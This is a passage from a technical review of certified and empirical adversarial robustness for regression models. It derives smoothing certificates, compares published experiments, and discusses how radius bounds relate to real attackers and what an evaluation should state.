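where log is the natural logarithm. A short derivation starts by writing both averages over the same noisy inputs. Let u = x + e be a noisy copy of the original input, and let w(u) be the likelihood ratio, which states how much more likely u is when the noise is centred on x + δ instead of x. Weighting each output by w gives the average around the perturbed input, so

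g(x + δ) − g(x) = average of (f(u) − g(x)) · (w(u) − 1)

Subtracting g(x) inside the brackets changes nothing, because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root mean squares. The mean square of the first factor is the output variance, which is at most C. For normal noise, the mean square of the second factor is exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. For any perturbation of length up to R, therefore,

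|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √(C · (exp(R²/σ²) − 1))

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ and solving for R gives the formula.

With σ = 0.5, τ = 10 and C = 25, the radius R is 0.5 × √(log 5), or 0.634. The outputs have a standard deviation of 5, half the tolerance. If τ is much smaller than the standard deviation, R is roughly στ/√C, so halving the tolerance halves the radius.

Zhang and Frank reach the same result by searching for the function that would shift the average most. Its output rises exponentially in the direction of the perturbation. This function meets the bound exactly, so no formula based on the variance alone can do better. A real model is usually less extreme. In the tree example, with a tolerance of €5,000, the formula certifies a radius of 0.176, while the true radius is 0.27 for the smoothed tree and 0.1 for the original tree.

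### Adding the gradient

The variance doesn't distinguish a steady slope from a sharp bend that an attacker could exploit. Zhang and Frank therefore also use G, the gradient of the smoothed prediction. The noisy outputs already contain this information, because a result known as Stein's lemma gives

G = average of f(x + e) · e / σ²

so the evaluator doesn't need the model's own derivatives.

The gradient splits the output into a linear part, Gᵀe, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the noise. The linear part has a variance of σ²‖G‖², which leaves at most C − σ²‖G‖² for the remainder. The likelihood ratio splits in the same way. A perturbation of length R shifts the linear part by at most R‖G‖, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift of the remainder. Together, the largest possible shift is

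R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The certified radius is the R at which this equals τ. There is no closed formula for it, but the shift always grows with R, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. For σ = 0.5, τ = 10 and C = 25, the results are:

| Length of the gradient | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| unknown (variance only) | 0.634 |
| 0 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.645 |
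| 6.34 | 0.634 |
| 9 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 1.000 |

A steeper gradient first lowers the radius and then raises it. At a gradient length of 10, the linear part accounts for all of the variance, so the model must be linear and the radius is τ/10. At 6.34, the gradient matches that of the worst function for the variance alone, so knowing it doesn't help. Since the radius can fall or rise with the gradient, Zhang and Frank calculate a confidence interval for the gradient's length and use the value in it that gives the smallest radius. They need only the length, which is much easier to estimate than the direction when the input has many dimensions.

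If the outputs have known limits, such as −180 and 180 degrees, the certificate can be tighter still, because the worst function cannot rise indefinitely. The certificate then also depends on the average output, which determines how far the function can move in either direction before reaching a limit. Zhang and Frank prove that the worst function varies only along the gradient. This reduces the search from functions of hundreds of pixels to functions of one variable.

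### Digits and faces

The main experiments compared these certificates with α-smoothing on two tasks. In the first, a small neural network estimated how far a handwritten digit had been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. In the second, an existing model estimated people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. Each test used 100 images and the noise level that gave each method its largest mean radius. Both variance methods in the table also used the limits on the output.

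| Task | Certificate | Noise σ | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 |
| Rotation | variance | 0.06 | 0.090 |
| Rotation | variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 |
| Age | α-smoothing | 0.75 | 0.817 |
| Age | variance | 0.75 | 1.651 |
| Age | variance and gradient | 0.75 | 2.152 |

On the digits, the variance alone did worse than α-smoothing, so the advantage came from the gradient. Once σ reached 0.5, α-smoothing certified no radius for any digit, because it needs most individual outputs to be within 10 degrees and heavy noise scatters them too widely. An average can remain stable even when the individual outputs are widely scattered.

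The rotation figures compare different smoothed models as well as different proofs. More noise makes a model smoother, and with enough noise its average prediction might hardly depend on the image. The model would then have a large certified radius but be useless. Zhang and Frank check for this on the digits by also counting the predictions that were both correct to within 10 degrees and certified at a given radius. At a radius of 0.15, the share was 95% for the variance and gradient method, 39% for α-smoothing and 2% for the variance alone, so the larger radii on this task did not come from a model that ignored its input.

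On the age task, all three methods used the same noise, so their proofs can be compared more directly. α-smoothing certified no radius for 59 of the 100 faces. It had the larger radius on 24 faces, by an average of 0.234, while the variance and gradient method had the larger radius on the other 76, by an average of 1.830. However, noise with σ = 0.75 is heavy for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not retrain the model for it. The mean radius of 2.152 should be read alongside the accuracy of the smoothed age estimates, which they report separately.

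The radius might have been even larger with a different output limit. Ages in the data run from 0 to 116, but the certificate assumes outputs from −M to M. Zhang and Frank set M to 116, which, as described, allows negative ages. Subtracting 58 from every output would reduce M to 58 without changing any shift, and a narrower range can only tighten the bound.

Zhang and Frank used a "success probability" of 0.9 for every method, but the term has two meanings. For α-smoothing, it is the probability that a prediction under attack is acceptable, while for their own method it is the confidence that the whole certificate is correct. Using 0.9 for both therefore doesn't make the guarantees equally strict. A user who needs every prediction to stay within 6 years would prefer the second guarantee.

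They also tested three simple functions with two inputs, for which they could closely approximate the true radius. The variance and gradient method certified larger mean radii than α-smoothing in all six comparisons, ranging from 0.250 against 0.231 to 0.448 against 0.186. No certificate exceeded the true radius, but each function had only ten test points.

### When an attack beats a certificate

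The formulas are exact when given the true variance and gradient, but the evaluator can only estimate them. For classifiers and for α-smoothing, the unknown quantity is a proportion, for which exact confidence limits exist. Zhang and Frank use intervals for the variance and gradient that become accurate only as the sample grows, and they acknowledge that strict validity is not guaranteed. In a test on one digit, the certified radius was within 10% of its large-sample value with 5,000 noisy copies and within 5% with 10,000.

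Rare extreme outputs are the main danger. Suppose a price model returns the same value for nearly every noisy copy but adds €1 million for one in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 copies misses the extreme value nine times out of ten. The estimated variance is then zero and the certified radius is unlimited. With prices in thousands of euros, the true variance is 10, which gives a radius of only 1.1σ for a tolerance of €5,000. Limits on the output reduce this problem by restricting how extreme a rare value can be.

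To check the certificates, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed digit model with projected gradient descent at σ = 0.5. For 2 of the 100 digits, the attack found a harmful perturbation inside the certified radius. They attribute this to sampling error and note that 2% is below the 5% failure rate they had allowed for. But 2% is a lower limit, because the attack may have missed other failures. In the worse of the two cases, the harmful perturbation was only 39% of the certified radius. That error is much larger than the few per cent in the convergence test, so sampling error may not be the whole explanation.

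Most certificates were conservative. For 82 digits, the attack needed a perturbation that was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius (0.504 against 0.146). The true radius lies between the two, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack. The average leaves out 18 digits for which the attack found no harmful perturbation up to a length of 5. If their certified radii were typical, their ratio was at least 34, so the average ratio over the whole test set is higher than 3.4.

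Certified radii are also small when the attacker may change every pixel. A perturbation of length 0.210 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels changes each by 0.0075. An ℓ2 certificate for d inputs also gives an ℓ∞ certificate, but with the radius divided by √d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, where √d is 388, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees stability only for changes of up to 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step on the 8-bit scale. Zhang and Frank cite proofs that smoothing can't avoid this reduction in high dimensions without losing accuracy, and they say that the gradient improves only the constant factor.

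### Intervals that contain the true value

A constant model has an unlimited certified radius, however inaccurate it is, because its prediction never changes. Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee that also reflects accuracy. Ordinary conformal prediction turns a prediction into an interval, using the model's errors on cases it was not trained on. Suppose the price model is tested on 99 flats that were not in its training data, and the 90th smallest error is €15,000. For a new flat from the same population, an interval of €15,000 on either side of the estimate contains the true price with a probability of at least 90%.

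An attack breaks this guarantee by moving the estimate. If a certificate shows that the estimate can move by at most €5,000 within the radius, the evaluator can widen the interval to €20,000 on either side. The wider interval around the attacked estimate then contains the price whenever the narrower one around the original estimate does. The evaluator sees only the altered record, but can compute the certificate around it because the original lies within the same radius. If the certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

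*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) states the general guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the set of predicted values contains the true label for every perturbed version of the input within the radius. Its method runs the model on noisy copies of the input and accepts a candidate label if it fits a large enough share of the copies well enough. The method needs one certificate in total and about 150 copies per image on a standard dataset of small photographs, whereas earlier methods needed a separate certificate for each case and about 10,000 copies to keep the sets small.

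They demonstrate it on image classifiers, for which the set is a list of labels. Unlike earlier methods, theirs does not require the measure of agreement between input and label to have fixed limits. This would suit regression, where an error, such as that of a price estimate, has no natural upper limit.

A conformal interval for the constant price model would be very wide because the model's ordinary errors are large, so it would reveal a flaw that a stability certificate can't. But the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the population, whereas a certificate applies to an individual flat. The 10% of flats outside their intervals could all be in one district. The conformal guarantee also uses the original true value as its reference, so it covers a falsified record but not a real change to the flat.

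### Smoothing predicted paths

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to models that predict where road users will go. The defence averages the predictions for many noisy versions of a recorded path. Averaging may weaken attacks in practice, but it doesn't by itself give a planner a number to rely on. To get one, an evaluator would have to use one of the certificates above to calculate a radius for each path at a given tolerance in metres.

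Such a certificate would cover every path within R, including those that no car could drive. It would be safe but cautious, since an impossible path may limit the radius. The radius may also be too small to cover the attacks that matter. An attacker who shifts six recorded positions by 1 metre each, the limit in the 2022 study of trajectory attacks, produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.45 metres. A certified radius of 0.5 metres would leave most of those attacks uncovered.

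The noise can also make the paths unrealistic. Adding independent noise of 0.1 metres to each position changes the apparent acceleration by √6 × 0.1/Δt², where Δt is the time between recordings. At intervals of 0.5 seconds this is about 1 m/s², which is common in everyday driving. At 0.1 seconds it is about 24 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage, so the model would have to predict from paths unlike any in its training data. Adding the noise to the acceleration and steering instead would keep the noisy copies closer to real driving. The certified radius would then limit changes to the controls, and an evaluator would have to work out separately which paths it covers.

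## How far does a result under a chosen bound apply to real attackers?

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. If overstating a flat's area by 2 square metres doesn't raise the estimate enough, the seller can try 10. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) describe the attacker's budget in the usual formulation as "self-imposed". They also report a growing dispute over whether p-norms mean anything for data other than images. Researchers adopted these norms for images, where a small norm was meant to keep a change invisible to people, and some researchers doubt their value even there.

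A result under a chosen bound can overstate or understate a model's robustness to real attackers. A model that withstands changes of 0.1 to every input may fail when someone changes a single input by 0.5. A model may also be safe in practice despite failing within the bound, if the damaging perturbation produces an unrealistic input, such as a path that no car could drive or a house with 4.5 rooms.

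One reply is that the bound is meant to standardize measurement, not to predict what attackers will do, because two models can be compared only if both face the same bound. Schmalfuss and colleagues designed their optical flow attack for such comparisons, whether or not anyone could carry it out in practice.

Nguyen and Raff treat adversarial perturbations as a symptom of numerical instability, where a small change in a function's input causes a large change in its output. This instability matters even if nobody attacks the model, because sensor errors and typing mistakes are small changes too. But a worst-case test exaggerates the danger from these errors, because they mostly cancel out. In a linear model with 384 equally weighted inputs, changing every input by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the prediction about 20 times as far as random changes of the same size typically do.

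These replies justify comparing models, or describing their stability, under a stated bound. Calling a model secure requires evidence that real attackers can't exceed the bound, or would be caught if they did. Imgrund and colleagues looked for such evidence by tying their limit on changes to weather data to the influence of one satellite among a hundred.

### An early regression study at a single radius

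Nguyen and Raff trained small networks with one hidden layer on five public datasets, one of which has two outcomes to predict. Within their ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they ran FGSM with a single step and PGD with ten steps of 0.025, and compared three defences:

- The pseudo-Huber loss replaces the squared error in training. It grows more slowly for large errors, so outliers have less influence.
- Gradient regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, which is the dual norm for an ℓ∞ attacker.
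- ANSR, their own method, samples random points around each training example and penalises only unexpectedly large changes in the prediction.

The table shows mean squared errors on the test data, averaged over six training runs. The last four columns are errors under PGD.

| Predicted quantity (inputs) | No defence, no attack | No defence | Pseudo-Huber | Gradient regularisation | ANSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
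| House prices in Boston (13) | 14.7 | 48.9 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Murders in a community (101) | 1,840 | 2,010 | 354 | 1,910 | 287 |
| Position of a CT image in the body (384) | 94.1 | 522 | 545 | 376 | 321 |
| Risk score of a program (482) | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.287 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Decay of a ship's compressor (16) | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine (16) | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0154 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

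ANSR had the lowest error under attack in five of the six rows. The result is clearest for Boston, where prices are in thousands of dollars. The attack raised the undefended network's typical error from about $3,800 to $7,000, while ANSR limited the error under attack to $5,000 with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

On the murder data, ANSR's error under attack was a seventh of the undefended network's, mostly because ANSR was more accurate even without an attack. Its error without an attack was 252, compared with 1,840 for the undefended network. The attack added 170 to the undefended network's error and 35 to ANSR's. Nguyen and Raff measure errors against the original label, so better ordinary accuracy also counts as robustness. The turbine result is weaker still, because the gap of 0.0005 between ANSR and no defence is far smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard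 deviation of about 0.0045).

The exception is the risk score for programs, where gradient regularisation did best. Here PGD caused less error (0.157) than FGSM (0.169), even though it used the same radius and more steps. PGD must have missed worse perturbations, so 0.157 underestimates the worst case. Combining all three defences made this model look very stable, since the attack raised its error only from 0.181 to 0.194. But 0.181 is nearly three times the undefended network's error without an attack.

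Nguyen and Raff remark that most earlier work implicitly assumes that the defender knows ε, and they keep this assumption so that their results are comparable. Gradient regularisation depends on it directly, because the theory sets the penalty weight equal to ε. In the experiments, the defender also knows the attack, since Nguyen and Raff tuned all three defences to lower the error under PGD at 0.1, the same attack used in the final test. For the program data, the tuning chose a penalty weight of 2.9, which is 29 times the theoretical value. ANSR bases its sampling distance on the spacing of the training examples instead of on ε, but the tuning also scaled that distance to suit the known attack. Every attack used a radius of 0.1, so the study gives no evidence about an attacker who uses 0.2.

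### Training for one attacker and meeting another

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) examines what happens when the defender's assumption about the attacker is wrong. Let S be the set of perturbed inputs that the defender trains against, and T the set that the attacker can use. If T lies inside S, the worst loss over S is an upper limit on the loss the attacker can cause. The difficult case is when T contains all of S and more.

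Dai and colleagues split a model into a part that extracts features from the input and a top layer that turns the features into an output. They define the variation V(T) as the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in T, averaged over the data. Let σ limit how steeply the top layer responds to the features, and ρ how steeply the loss responds to the output. Then

average worst loss over T − average worst loss over S ≤ ρ · σ · V(T)

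S always contains the original input, so the worst loss over S is at least the original loss. The gap on the left therefore can't exceed the average rise in loss from the original input to the worst input in T. The features move by at most V(T) on average between those two inputs, and the top layer and the loss can magnify that movement by factors of at most σ and ρ, respectively.

The theorem is about classifiers, and most of the experiments use images. But the argument above doesn't use classes, so it also applies to regression if the slope of the loss is bounded. Absolute error meets this condition with ρ = 1. Squared error gets steeper as the error grows, so it meets the condition only if the errors are bounded. If the prediction itself is the feature, V(T) is the average distance between the highest and lowest predictions the attacker can reach.

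For the flat model, let S be an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 and T the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, which contains S. The estimate can move by €4,820 in either direction within S and by €7,500 within T. If the model is accurate on unaltered records, the worst error is €2,680 larger under T than under S. The theorem guarantees only that the increase is at most €15,000. Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be quite loose.

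A developer who doesn't know T can't calculate V(T) either. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an "expansion function", which gives an upper limit on V(T) from V(S) for every model of a certain type. They prove that one exists for linear features and p-norm attackers if the features don't respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. For a linear model with d inputs and a single output, going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ at the same radius multiplies the variation by at most √d, which is 1.73 for three inputs. The flat model's factor is 1.56. No such function exists in general if S contains only the original input, so training without any attack gives no general upper limit on V(T).

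Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks. They measured the variation of 315 saved versions of 15 image classifiers. Doubling an ℓ∞ radius from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. Adding ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 to an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 multiplied the variation by up to 16. They observed these increases on one type of network, and another network could exceed them.

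Protection against one attack can carry over poorly to others. One network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 classified 47.5% of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 28.1% at a radius of 12/255, and to 4.4% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly. Penalising the variation during training raised the 4.4% to 18.6%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.8% to 72.9%.

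### Does a certificate make a model secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a robustness result under a chosen bound doesn't apply to real attackers. They write mostly about classifiers, but their main point also applies to regression. A certificate describes how the model behaves around the input it received, and an attacker may already have altered that input.

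In the flat example, the seller's false record gives an estimate of €322,000 instead of €300,000. A certificate around the false record correctly guarantees that the estimate moves by no more than €5,000 within a radius of 0.104. The honest record is 0.5 away, so the guarantee doesn't cover the seller's change. The honest record would receive the same certificate, so a buyer can't use the certificate to tell the two records apart.

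The certificate does help if the buyer knows that the seller can't move the record further than the certified radius. The honest record then lies inside the radius, so the lie can have shifted the estimate by at most €5,000. Cullen and colleagues accept the equivalent point for classifiers, but add that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

They also prove what radius a certificate guarantees when the attacker works under a different norm. For the flat model, the ℓ2 radius of 0.104 also holds for ℓ1 perturbations, but it shrinks to 0.060 for ℓ∞ perturbations. Rotating or shifting an image may be easy and hard to notice, but the change usually falls outside any p-norm certificate. A published certificate can even help an attacker, since it shows where a search would find nothing. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

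Their paper also raises the best objection to its own position, that a partial guarantee still improves security. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other safeguards, and they call the likely result "security theatre". They support this claim about users' behavior by argument and call for studies of what users expect from certificates, so the size of the risk is unknown.

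The reply is strongest when a certificate is one safeguard among several. Suppose a surveyor's visit would expose any false record more than 0.1 away from the honest one. A certificate with a radius of 0.104 then covers the false records that the surveyor would miss. Without the visit, the seller can submit a false record outside that radius, where the certificate no longer applies.

### Results over many radii

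An evaluator who doesn't know how large a perturbation attackers will use can report results for a range of radii. For classifiers, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest label-changing perturbation found for each input and use these to draw a robustness curve, which plots accuracy under attack against the radius.

No single attack is best on every input, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the shortest perturbation that any of them finds. To limit computation, a greedy procedure adds attack runs one at a time, choosing whichever improves the curve most per extra pass through the model, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They chose the combinations using 17 defended classifiers, then tested them on 13 others against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many benchmarks use. With 12,000 passes, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best-known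 curve on all 13 classifiers under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the one ℓ∞ radius that benchmarks normally report, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13.

A model's robustness curve under one norm doesn't predict its curve under another. Of 20 classifiers for small colour photographs, the one that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so a defence that blocks gradients may still appear more robust than it is.

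The study covers only classifiers. The regression counterpart is a plot of the worst-case deviation D(ε) against ε. For a test set, the evaluator can plot the average D(ε) or the share of inputs whose D(ε) exceeds τ. The true curve never falls, because every perturbation allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one. If a measured curve dips, the search at the larger radius has failed to find the worst case, and the evaluator can reuse the perturbation found at the smaller radius.

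Two invented models show that a ranking can reverse more than once as the radius grows. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the linear model of flat prices has a deviation of D(ε) = 75ε, in thousands of euros. The second model has a deviation of only 30ε, but it also puts flats into size bands and adds €20,000 to its prediction once the area is overstated by more than 0.2.

| Radius ε | D(ε), linear model | D(ε), model with size bands |
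|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | €3,750 | €1,500 |
| 0.1 | €7,500 | €3,000 |
| 0.3 | €22,500 | €29,000 |
| 0.5 | €37,500 | €35,000 |

The ranking reverses at a radius of 0.2 and again at about 0.44. It also depends on the tolerance τ. With τ = €5,000, the linear model fails first, at a radius of 0.067, compared with 0.167 for the model with size bands. With τ = €25,000, the model with size bands fails first, just beyond 0.2, and the linear model fails at 0.33.

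Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by the area under the curve so that they don't have to choose a radius. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show at which radii a model is robust. For the two price models, the areas up to a radius of 0.5 differ by only 4%, even though at a radius of 0.1 one model deviates two and a half times as far as the other.

Curves can also save computing time. In one comparison, a classifier's curve after 4,000 passes already lay below another's after 12,000 at every radius. More searching could only lower it, so Scionis and colleagues rejected that classifier with a third of the computation. In regression, more searching can only raise the curve of D(ε), so an evaluator can reject a model whose curve is already too high. This doesn't prove that the preferred model is more robust, though, because a better search might find worse perturbations for it too.

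### Two attacks at two radii

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) shows how easily a results table can mix up the radius and the attack. It compares methods that train a network to discard information it doesn't need for its prediction. On four ordinary datasets, it tests them with FGSM at a radius of 0.1 and with five steps of PGD at a radius of 0.3. The root mean squared errors for two of the methods on Californian house prices are:

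| Method | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CS-IB (the paper's own) | 0.635 | 0.755 |
| NIB | 0.641 | 0.732 |

PGD was allowed perturbations three times as large, so the higher errors in its column don't show that it is the stronger attack. The methods also rank differently in the two columns. NIB may be more robust at larger radii, or PGD may be worse at finding damaging perturbations for it, and these figures don't show which. The paper says that CS-IB outperforms the other methods under both attacks, which is true in 11 of its 12 comparisons but not in this one.

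PGD may also have searched badly, or the network may respond less and less to larger changes. Without an attack, the CS-IB error was about 0.25, so FGSM added almost 0.4. If the network were roughly linear, tripling the radius would take the error above 1, but PGD reached only 0.755. Running both attacks at both radii would show how much of the difference comes from the attack and how much from the radius. Nguyen and Raff used the same radius for both attacks, and on the Boston data PGD raised the error only from 48.3 to 48.9.

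The gap between the radii may be far wider on the paper's two image datasets. FGSM used a radius of 1/255 there, and the description gives no separate PGD radius for images. If PGD kept the radius of 0.3, its radius was about 77 times as large as FGSM's.

### What an evaluation has to state

A reader can judge whether a result applies to a particular attacker only if the evaluation gives its conditions. For the flat model, a complete statement might look like this:

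| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature scaling | one unit is 20 square metres, 500 metres or 15 years |
| Norm | ℓ∞, so that each input has its own limit |
| Radius and its reason | 0.05, because a survey would expose errors of more than 1 square metre or 25 metres |
| Feasible set | area and distance may change but must stay positive; age is fixed by public records |
| Reference value | the prediction on the honest record, with ordinary accuracy reported separately |
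| Output tolerance | €5,000, the error that the buyer can absorb |
| Attacker's knowledge | the model's weights |
| Search effort | none needed, because a formula gives the exact maximum |

Under these conditions, the seller can shift the estimate by at most 0.05 × (40 + 25) = 3.25 thousand euros, or €3,250, which is within the tolerance. If a seller can mislead the surveyor, the reason for the radius no longer holds, and a reader can see that the result doesn't apply.

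The entry on search effort needs more detail for a neural network. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested them on classifiers for seven datasets. An attack's success depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the classifier had been trained to resist attacks. An evaluation should therefore name every attack it ran, with the number of steps and restarts. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of computation, because some attacks calculate the full Jacobian at every step and others only a single gradient. Passes through the model are easier to compare, and a second run with more passes shows whether the error is still rising. The choice of attacks matters as much as their number, as the tabular scores of 65 and 83 for the same model showed.

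NIST's 2025 taxonomy suggests two refinements to the list. It separates evasion from poisoning, so evaluators should also state that their result assumes no one has tampered with the training data or the model. It also includes grey-box attackers, so "limited knowledge" is too vague, and evaluators should specify whether the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the training data or the true value. The radius and the tolerance depend on the application, so they can't be taken from a taxonomy of attacks.

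Nguyen and Raff meet much of this standard by stating the norm, the radius, the reference value, the attacker's knowledge and the settings of both attacks. But they don't justify the radius of 0.1, specify a tolerance or say what counts as a valid record. They say only that they normalised the inputs "using training set statistics", so a reader can't tell whether 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation or a tenth of the range.
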